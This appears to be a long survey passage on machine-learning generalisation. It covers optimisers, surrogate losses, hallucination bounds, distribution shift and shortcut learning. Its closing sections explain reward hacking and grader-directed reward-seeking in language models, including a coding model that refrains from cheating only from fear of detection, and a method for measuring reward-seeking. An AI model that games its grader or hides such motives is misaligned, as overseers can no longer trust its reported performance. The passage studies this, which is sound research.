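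At equal pretraining loss, models trained with Muon and AdamW had almost the same average loss on downstream tasks. Nexus does not yet work when Muon replaces AdamW as the main optimiser.

### An almost constant gap between optimisers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found that changing the optimiser shifts the loss by almost the same amount on all validation text. They trained GPT-style models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with Adam, Muon and four other optimisers. Within each comparison, all runs used the same initial weights and data order, but each optimiser had its own learning rate. After 10,000 steps, the 124-million-parameter Muon model's loss was about 0.07 lower than the Adam model's across more than 20,000 validation batches, whether the batches were easy or hard.

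*Relative generalisation invariance* is the exact version of this pattern. It holds between models $A$ and $B$ if some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\ell_A(d) - \ell_B(d) = C$$

for every validation token $d$, where $\ell_A(d)$ and $\ell_B(d)$ are the two models' losses on that token. The pattern held approximately with other learning rates and initial weights, several attention designs, and models half as wide. It broke down between models with hidden states of 768 and 64 numbers. The weights and hidden states produced by different optimisers became less similar during training, so these internal differences did not lead to a different pattern of losses.

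Changing the training data had a much larger effect. If one model trained on general web text and the other on research papers or code, the pattern disappeared, even when both used Adam. When the models trained only on web text, the invariance also held on validation text from another web collection, but it was weaker on papers and code and absent on random tokens.

The definition refers to single tokens, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on batches, where averaging can hide large differences on individual tokens. Suppose 1% of the tokens in every batch are part of calculations, and one model's loss is 1 nat lower than the other's on these tokens and the same on the rest. The gap in mean loss is then exactly 0.01 nats on every batch.

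The test also tolerates some variation between batches. The agreement score is 1 minus the ratio of the gap's variance to the sum of the variances of the two models' batch losses, and the target is a score above 0.95. If each model's batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap can still have a standard deviation of up to about 0.03.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies largely agree about standard optimisers. Zhang and colleagues found a nearly constant gap between Adam and Muon, and Chen and colleagues found no advantage for Muon once the pretraining loss was equal.

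In the main run, Nexus lowered the pretraining loss by 0.004 but the loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.086, which does not fit a constant gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test Nexus, so this result would contradict only a broader claim that no training method can change the pattern of losses. They also found that changing the data changes the pattern, which fits the evidence that Nexus acts like a different data mixture.

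Results for GPT-2-small suggest that even standard optimisers can differ unevenly on unfamiliar text. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained this model on the web collection OpenWebText with AdamW and with Muon. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the loss on four kinds of text:

| Text | AdamW | Muon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
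| Instructions and answers | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Programming | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |
| Mathematics | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |

The gap is seven to nine times as large on the other three kinds of text as on the pretraining data. The gap may therefore be roughly constant only for text that resembles the training data. This could also explain why Chen and colleagues saw no special advantage for Muon, since their pretraining data included mathematics and other specialised subjects.

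Comparing the losses of the Nexus and AdamW models on each token would show where they differ. Training a model with AdamW on data with more of the scarce subjects would then test whether a better choice of data could achieve the same effect as Nexus.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller data set before using it, and two models with similar losses may respond differently to this further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied how the response depends on AdamW's weight decay, the setting $\lambda$ that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They pretrained models with different values of $\lambda$, which is usually 0.1, and fine-tuned each model on six reasoning tasks.

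| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best $\lambda$ for pretraining loss | Best $\lambda$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that performed best after fine-tuning was not the one with the lowest pretraining loss. Because the pretraining losses differed, the study does not isolate differences between models with the same loss. It does show that choosing a model by its pretraining loss can lead to fine-tuning the wrong one. It is also harder to compare optimisers fairly, because the settings that give an optimiser its lowest pretraining loss may not produce its best model for later use.

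Han and colleagues found that higher weight decay reduced overfitting and made classes easier to separate with a linear boundary in the network's internal representation. They suggest these effects may explain why the models adapt better.

### Whether to keep the same optimiser for fine-tuning

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning works best with the optimiser used in pretraining. They fine-tuned their GPT-2 models on mathematics, instructions or code, trying many learning rates and saving each run at several points. For any given loss on the new task, the matching optimiser led to a smaller rise in loss on the original text. Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, also retained more general knowledge when fine-tuned on mathematics with AdamW than with Muon, at the same level of mathematical ability.

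Liu and colleagues explain this by the shape of the pretraining loss around the trained weights. The gradient there is close to zero, so a small change $\Delta$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\frac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The increase therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. AdamW and Muon favour solutions under different norms, and models trained with AdamW had sparser internal activations than those trained with Muon. Under simplified assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that the pretraining optimiser's updates suit the curvature around the weights it produced.

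In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (October 2026), Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues found that matching the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers mattered less than the choice of fine-tuning optimiser. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters, using Muon at each step with a fixed probability and AdamW otherwise, then fine-tuned them in the same way on a broad mixture of tasks. They tested seven probabilities from 0 to 1 at each stage and repeated each of the 49 combinations three times. To measure the effect of matching, they subtracted the average effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers from each benchmark score. This left −0.2 points when both stages used only AdamW and +0.2 when both used only Muon. Scores generally rose with the share of Muon updates in fine-tuning.

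When Zhao and colleagues continued training on the original data instead, matching the optimisers helped at a fixed learning rate, but the benefit disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination of optimisers. Poor tuning can therefore look like an incompatibility between optimisers. This does not explain the results for GPT-2, because Liu and colleagues had also tried many learning rates.

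Both studies found that matching reduces forgetting. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting by the rise in pretraining loss, and found that less forgetting did not lead to better benchmark scores after fine-tuning on many kinds of tasks. Broad fine-tuning data may keep most of the tested abilities in use, unlike training only on mathematics. On Llama-2-7B, for which Liu and colleagues had preferred AdamW, broad fine-tuning gave an average score of 41.2% with Muon and 38.2% with AdamW.

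The case against matching is weaker for models with longer pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on eight times as much text and obtained these average scores after fine-tuning:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0% | 21.9% |
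| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7% | 27.6% |

Fine-tuning with Muon helped both models by similar amounts after less pretraining, but after more pretraining it added 2.9 points to the model pretrained with Muon and nothing to the one pretrained with AdamW. That difference is much larger than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, but Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining, so the effect might be specific to these models. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the two optimisers gave similar final accuracy whichever one they had used for pretraining.

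## Losses that stand in for the goal

Developers want a classifier to make few mistakes and a chatbot to give true answers, but the losses they minimise in training usually measure neither. A model can therefore have low population risk and no generalisation gap, and still do badly at the intended task.

### Why training does not count errors

The 0–1 loss, which counts errors, gives an optimiser no direction to follow. A very small change to a classifier's weights usually moves no training example across the decision boundary, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero.

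Minimising the count by other means is also hard, even for linear separators. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves this for inputs made of yes-or-no features. For any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a linear separator that labels a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the examples correctly, even when another separator labels $1 - \varepsilon$ of them correctly. Always predicting the more common label gets at least 50% right. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a separator that gets 51% right, even when one exists that gets 99% right.

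*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) notes that finding the best linear separator is tractable in the realisable case, where some separator makes no errors. The NP-hardness result also covers only algorithms that must return a linear separator. For other learners, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that no efficient algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the best separator's error rate, provided an unproved assumption about random logical formulas holds.

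### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate loss is a loss we minimise in place of the one we care about. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the model outputs a number $f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction. A surrogate $\phi(yf(x))$ is typically large when $yf(x)$ is negative, which means the prediction is wrong. If $\phi$ is convex and $f$ is linear in its weights, the training loss is also convex, so gradient methods can minimise it.

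Let $R(f)$ be the error rate and $R_\phi(f)$ the expected surrogate loss, and let $R^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ be the lowest values that any function can reach. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*,$$

where for a suitable convex $\phi$

$$\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - \inf_{\alpha}\Big[\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac{1-\theta}{2}\phi(-\alpha)\Big].$$

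A single input illustrates the inequality. Suppose its label is +1 in 70% of cases, so predicting −1 instead of +1 raises the error rate by 40 percentage points. Under the squared loss, $(1 - yf(x))^2$, the best output is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.84. Any output of zero or below has an expected loss of at least 1. The wrong prediction therefore adds at least 0.16 to the surrogate risk, which is the square of the increase in error rate, $0.4^2$. Because $\psi$ is convex, the inequality still holds after averaging over inputs.

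The last column below gives the largest excess error that the theorem allows when the surrogate risk is within 0.01 of its lowest possible value.

| Surrogate | $\phi(\alpha)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$ | $\theta$ | 1 |
| Squared | $(1-\alpha)^2$ | $\theta^2$ | 10 |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 14.1 |
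| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\frac12[(1+\theta)\ln(1+\theta) + (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)]$ | 14.1 |

An excess risk of 0.01 may be harder to reach with one loss than with another, so the hinge loss is not necessarily the best choice. The bounds for the other three losses also improve if the labels are almost equally likely for only a few inputs.

The theorem is useful only if the surrogate is *classification-calibrated*, which means that wherever one label is more likely, outputs that favour the other label have a strictly higher expected loss. A convex surrogate meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The loss that equals $e^{-2\alpha}$ for negative scores and $e^{-\alpha}$ for positive ones is convex and decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. The best output under this loss is 0 whether 60% of an input's labels are +1 or 60% are −1,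 so the output doesn't show which label is more common.

### When the class is too small

The theorem compares $f$ with the best of all functions, so it guarantees a low excess error only if the class contains functions whose surrogate risk is close to $R_\phi^*$. Fitting a straight line by least squares to the inputs 0, 0, 1 and 30, with labels −1, −1, +1 and +1, shows what can happen otherwise. The line crosses zero at 7.75 and misclassifies the example at 1, although a threshold at 0.5 makes no errors.

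| Input | Label | Output of the least-squares line | Output of the best line that crosses zero at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (twice) | −1 | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| 30 | +1 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Average squared loss | | 0.636 | 0.724 |

If new examples come from these four with equal probability, more data cannot help, because the best line under the squared loss has an error rate of 25%. Another line in the class makes no errors. The theorem still holds, but it only limits the error rate to $\sqrt{0.636}$, or about 80%. If the class allowed a separate output for each input, least squares would fit all four labels exactly.

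The squared loss fails here because it penalises outputs that are too large as well as outputs with the wrong sign. The line $2x - 1$ fits the first three examples perfectly, but its output at 30 is 59, which has a squared loss of 3,364. The hinge loss avoids this problem because it does not penalise large correct outputs.

But on other data, minimising the hinge loss can produce many more mistakes than necessary. Suppose there are ten examples at 0 labelled −1, ten at 1 labelled +1, and one at 30 with the wrong label, −1. The function $2x-1$ misclassifies only the example at 30, but its hinge loss there is 60. The linear function with the lowest average hinge loss outputs −1 everywhere and is wrong on ten of the 21 examples. If P ≠ NP, every surrogate that we can minimise efficiently over linear functions fails in this way on some data, because otherwise minimising it would solve the NP-hard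 problem above.

### Log loss and truth

The expected log loss of a language model is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of the text. If the text repeats a misconception in 10% of the relevant passages, the model with the lowest expected loss repeats it at the same rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would lead models to make false statements even if everything in the training text were true.

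A model that only repeated its training text would then make no errors. But it would give every other statement probability zero, so its log loss on new text would be infinite, as with the weather table. To achieve low population risk, a model must therefore give some probability to statements that were not in its training text. If no pattern distinguishes the true ones from the false, most of that probability goes to false statements.

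To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid statements, and the model's distribution is $\hat p$. They then turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The classifier's test examples are half valid statements drawn from $p$ and half errors drawn uniformly from $E$. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, then

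$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ assign to the set of statements above the threshold.

Suppose the statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and the training text covers 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A calibrated model gives each birthday it has seen a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all dates for the other 200 people. Each statement about those 200 people gets a probability just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects 20% of the valid test examples and has an error rate of 10%. The inequality implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

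The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. An error above the threshold contributes $1/(2|E|)$ to the classifier's error rate but more than $1/|E|$ to the model's, so it counts at least twice as much.
2. Valid statements below the threshold have some total probability $q$ under $p$ and add $q/2$ to the classifier's error rate. The model gives at least $q - \delta$ to everything below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can be on valid statements, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest is on errors.

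Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale the total to 1, the slope of the population log loss at $s = 1$ has size $\delta$, so if $\delta$ is not zero, changing $s$ slightly would lower the loss.

This argument concerns the population risk. ERM over all possible distributions would return the frequencies in the training text, which contains no false statements. In the birthday example, the resulting model gives each known birthday a probability of 1/800, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the lower bound falls below zero. The argument applies to real language models because they do not fit their training text exactly and because developers select them for low loss on new text.

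### Facts that appear once

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a corpus, but the share of facts that appear exactly once provides an estimate. If many facts have appeared only once, further text will probably contain many new ones. This method is the Good–Turing estimator, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already connected with hallucination in 2024.

The 2025 paper adds questions and the answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Let $s_1$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question has a definite answer exactly once in the data, and let $m$ be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99%,

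$$\mathrm{err} \ge s_1 - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthdays appear once and $\delta$ is zero, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million examples and 18.9% with a billion. Including "I don't know" in the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model gives that answer about as often as the text does, which may not match how often the model lacks the fact.

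The assumption of random facts excludes anything a model could work out from a pattern, such as spelling or arithmetic. Even for facts without a pattern, the singleton rate does not account for all errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, points out that models often invent references even though books and articles usually appear many times in training data. It attributes this to neural networks representing such facts poorly.

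Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 version of the bound. They trained models on 10,000 film records to predict each entry from the previous one alone, and varied how often facts repeated. The rate of false records rose from about 0% to 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, which may explain why the increase was not steeper. Such simple models can also combine parts of different true records into a false one, so some errors may not come from missing facts. In further tests, which included fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40%, as the theory allows.

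### Models that are not calibrated

These bounds apply to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated to the distribution of text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They use the 2024 framework, where true statements are rare and, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one unseen statement in 365 is true, on average 364/365 of the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. An uncalibrated model can therefore avoid hallucination only if it almost never produces a statement outside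 its training data.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned addition can produce correct sums that its training text never contained. Das and Srivastava also note that the framework defines truth only by reference to the source of the text. If the source is Wikipedia, every statement in it counts as a fact and every other statement as a hallucination.

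### Limited memory

Models might also make false statements about facts they have seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that sees every fact in training but can store only a limited number of bits about them. The model is scored by log loss on its confidence that a given statement is a fact. When facts are rare among plausible statements, the best use of the memory is to give every fact high confidence, most non-facts zero confidence, and the remaining non-facts the same confidence as facts. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about everything, would increase the loss.

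A model that uses $b$ bits per fact gives a fraction of about $2^{-b}$ of false statements the same confidence as a fact. At 10 bits, this is about one in 1,000. If false statements outnumber facts by 10,000 to 1, the model then accepts about ten false statements for every fact. At 20 bits, it accepts about one for every 100 facts.

Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger language models fine-tuned on identification numbers and ISBNs. These experiments test whether a model recognises facts, not whether it can generate them. Still, limited memory could help explain the invented references, since a model may not store a title accurately even when it is mentioned repeatedly. It also suggests letting the model look facts up as a remedy, rather than collecting more text.

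### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who select models by accuracy favour models that guess.

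For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. The table shows the results before and after this change. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score if each error costs one point |
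|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

All four models became less accurate, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would reject the change even though it removed a third or more of the wrong answers. Penalising errors reverses the ranking. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$, which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

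Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. When they did this, the models abstained more at higher thresholds. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models still scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. A stated penalty is also only a stand-in for the harm an error would do, and users rarely specify one.

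## Equal training risk, different behaviour on new kinds of data

A model can fail on new kinds of data even when the loss measures exactly what the developer wants and the model's population risk is zero. Suppose that in a set of photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier uses the animal's shape and another uses the background. Both have zero error on the training set and on any test set from the same source. In a new set of photographs, each animal is equally likely to stand on grass or sand. The shape classifier still makes no errors, while the background classifier is wrong half the time.

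This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. More photographs from the original source would not help, because the two animal classifiers agree on every photograph that source can produce. The fog entry in the weather table was different, because foggy mornings occur in that town and more days of data would eventually have filled the gap.

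### What ERM can still guarantee

Let $D$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one. Their *total variation distance*, $\mathrm{TV}(D,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, every model satisfies

$$R_Q(h) \le R_D(h) + \mathrm{TV}(D,Q).$$

The expected loss can rise only because $Q$ gives some examples more probability than $D$ does. That extra probability adds up to the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(D,Q)$, and since the loss is at most 1, the expected loss rises by at most that amount. If uniform convergence holds with gaps of at most $\varepsilon$, the risk of ERM on the new data is therefore at most the lowest training-distribution risk in the class plus $2\varepsilon + \mathrm{TV}(D,Q)$.

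In the example, mismatched photographs (cows on sand and camels on grass) have probability 0 under $D$ and 1/2 under $Q$, so the distance is 1/2 if the photographs are otherwise alike. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 50%, which the background classifier reaches. The bound is the same for the shape classifier, so it gives no reason to prefer either one. If every photograph in the new set were mismatched, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow any error rate.

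Ben-David and colleagues published a finer version in 2010 that counts only differences between $D$ and $Q$ that affect how often two models in the class disagree. It takes the largest change in that disagreement rate over all pairs of models, which a developer can estimate from unlabelled photographs. The bound also includes the lowest sum of risks on $D$ and $Q$ that a single model in the class can reach, and estimating that requires labels from $Q$. For the cows and camels, the largest change is again 1/2, because the shape and background classifiers never disagree under $D$ and disagree on half the photographs under $Q$.

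We can give a stronger guarantee when the new data only change the proportions of familiar cases. If no example is more than $W$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $D$, then $R_Q(h) \le W R_D(h)$. An error rate of zero stays at zero, and when $W$ is 10, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1%. The bound doesn't apply if the new data include mismatched photographs, because these never occur under $D$ and so no finite $W$ meets the condition.

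### Equal test scores and unequal stress tests

A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained each system, changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that did not affect its held-out performance. They then ran stress tests of specific behaviours that matter in practice, including one on retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

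The retrained models differed from one another on the stress tests, so the training data and the held-out score had not determined their behaviour there, and an arbitrary choice did. If all the models had become worse by the same amount, the new inputs might simply have been harder. A held-out test set gives a tight guarantee for one model on one distribution, but here it could not show which models would cope with the change. Nexus produced a similar situation in language models, which had almost equal pretraining losses but differed more on other text.

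Retraining with several seeds is an easy check, but agreement between the runs is weak evidence that the behaviour is right, because the models may all have learned to use the background.

### Small groups inside a good average

In practice a misleading cue usually has some exceptions in the training data. Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang studied this in 2019 with Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds:

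| Bird and background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A large image network trained by ERM fitted every training image. Its test accuracy was 97.3% with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Overall accuracy can stay high because a 40% error rate in a group the size of the smallest one adds less than half a percentage point to the overall error. The guarantee for changed proportions doesn't help either, because if all new photographs came from the smallest group, $W$ would be about 86, and the bound on the error rate, 86 times 2.7%, would be more than 100%.

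*Group-robust* risk minimisation replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max_g \hat R_g(h).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high loss, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. But if a network fits every training image, every group has almost zero loss, so the ERM solution is also nearly optimal for the new objective. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong weight decay, which stopped the network from memorising the exceptions.

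| Setting | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group-robust, average | Group-robust, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

Strong weight decay made ERM perform much worse on the smallest groups, because when a network can't fit every image, the first ones it fails to fit are those that contribute least to the average loss.

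The method requires someone to identify and label the groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that a small labelled set can be enough. They took a network trained by ordinary ERM and retrained only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75% to about 93%. So the network had already learned to represent the bird, and the main fault was in how the last layer weighted features of the bird and the background.

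### Invariant risk minimisation and DomainBed

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version penalises any environment in which rescaling the model's output $f$ would lower the loss:

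$$\min_f \sum_e \Big[\hat R_e(f) + \lambda \Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\hat R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the test problem from "Invariant Risk Minimization", a model sorts coloured digits into two classes. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so ERM relies on colour, the better cue on average. But a model that uses colour should be 90% confident in one environment and 80% in the other, and no single classifier can be both. A model that uses shape should be 75% confident in each. In the test environment, colour is right only 10% of the time, and ERM's accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 67% for the paper's method, IRM.

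Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can't help with the cows and camels if the background matches the animal in every training environment, because a classifier that uses the background is then as good in each one as a classifier that uses the animal. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski also proved in 2020 that, in a linear setting, IRM can still produce a classifier that relies on unstable features unless there are more training environments than such features.

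Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind in DomainBed (2020), a suite of seven image data sets, each with several domains, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and gave each method the same tuning budget. No method beat well-tuned ERM by more than about one percentage point on average. Tuning a method on the test domain can make it look much better than ERM, but a user facing an unknown shift has no test domain to tune on.

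Two 2025 studies change how we should read that result. Teterwak and colleagues split the DomainBed images by how well a pretrained model already matched them to their labels. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images but all struggled on the rest, so much of the apparent progress since 2020 may come from better pretraining. Salaudeen and colleagues argued that many popular benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that makes a misleading cue harmful. If so, ERM's good scores on them aren't evidence that it copes with such shifts. The evidence for group-robust training is clearer, but only where the developer knows which groups to protect.

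### Why simple cues win

A small model shows how gradient descent can produce a model that relies on the background even when the shape is equally informative. The background $b$ and the shape $s$ are each +1 or −1, and both match the label in every training example. The model predicts $w b + a_1 a_2 s$, so the background is multiplied by one weight and the shape by two, like a cue that requires an extra layer. We start with $w = 0$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 0.1$, and lower the squared loss with very small gradient steps.

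The gradient for $w$ is large from the start, but the gradient for $a_1$ is multiplied by $a_2$, which is still small. By the time the model fits the data, $w$ is about 0.93 and the product $a_1a_2$ about 0.07. The loss is then zero, so the model stops learning about shape, and its predictions follow the background when the two cues conflict.

If a few training examples break the pattern, this small model can fit them all only with $w = 0$ and $a_1a_2 = 1$, so it eventually has to use shape. A large network can instead keep the background as its main cue and fit the exceptions through other details. This probably happened with the 56 waterbirds on land, since the network fitted all of them and still did badly on new ones.

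In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this preference with images that combine a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training images, either half is enough to determine the label. A standard network with the activation $\max(0,z)$ relied entirely on the digit, so its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance, on test images where only the photograph was informative.

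They then replaced the activation with a curve of about 50 adjustable points. An outer loop tuned the curve for accuracy on validation images, while an inner loop trained a freshly initialised network with each version. A curve tuned on images where only the photograph was informative made the network rely more on the photograph, with no other change to the architecture. The preference for simple cues is therefore not an unavoidable effect of SGD. With enough training steps, however, the network came to rely mainly on the digit again. The remedy needed validation images in which the two cues conflicted, so someone had to know about the shortcut beforehand.

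Simple cues are often the right ones, and the learned activations brought almost no improvement on ordinary image classification. They helped on problems where a small change in the input can change the answer abruptly. In electricity price data, for example, Saturday may be very different from Friday. Networks with a learned activation converged about ten times faster on modular addition.

### From cues to goals

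In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy chooses actions, and training raises its average reward over the training environments. Reward takes the place of negative loss, and policies that pursue different goals can earn the same average reward in training, just as different classifiers can have the same training risk.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue something other than the coin. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and putting the coin in a random place in a few per cent of the training levels made it much rarer.

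Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn one or more tasks in turn. Across more than 100 such training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments, they found that salient features helped drive the agents' behaviour, a finding similar to the shortcut results for images.

A language model could learn to do what its developer intends, or it could learn a shortcut, which is to work out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, both produce the same behaviour and the same reward. More generally, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that different motivations, from pursuing reward to an almost arbitrary long-term goal, can all lead to behaviour that training reinforces.

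Reward-seeking in this sense differs from *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of the difference. A well-known boat-racing agent that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that leaves the tests alone only because it reasons that a grader would catch it cheating would be seeking reward without hacking it.

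### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The method has three steps.

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority (the users, the developer's leadership or, as a control, EU law) wants the opposite.
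2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure the difference in behaviour.

Two opposed preferences are essential. In early trials with documents about a single authority, models inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour did not show which authority they were following.

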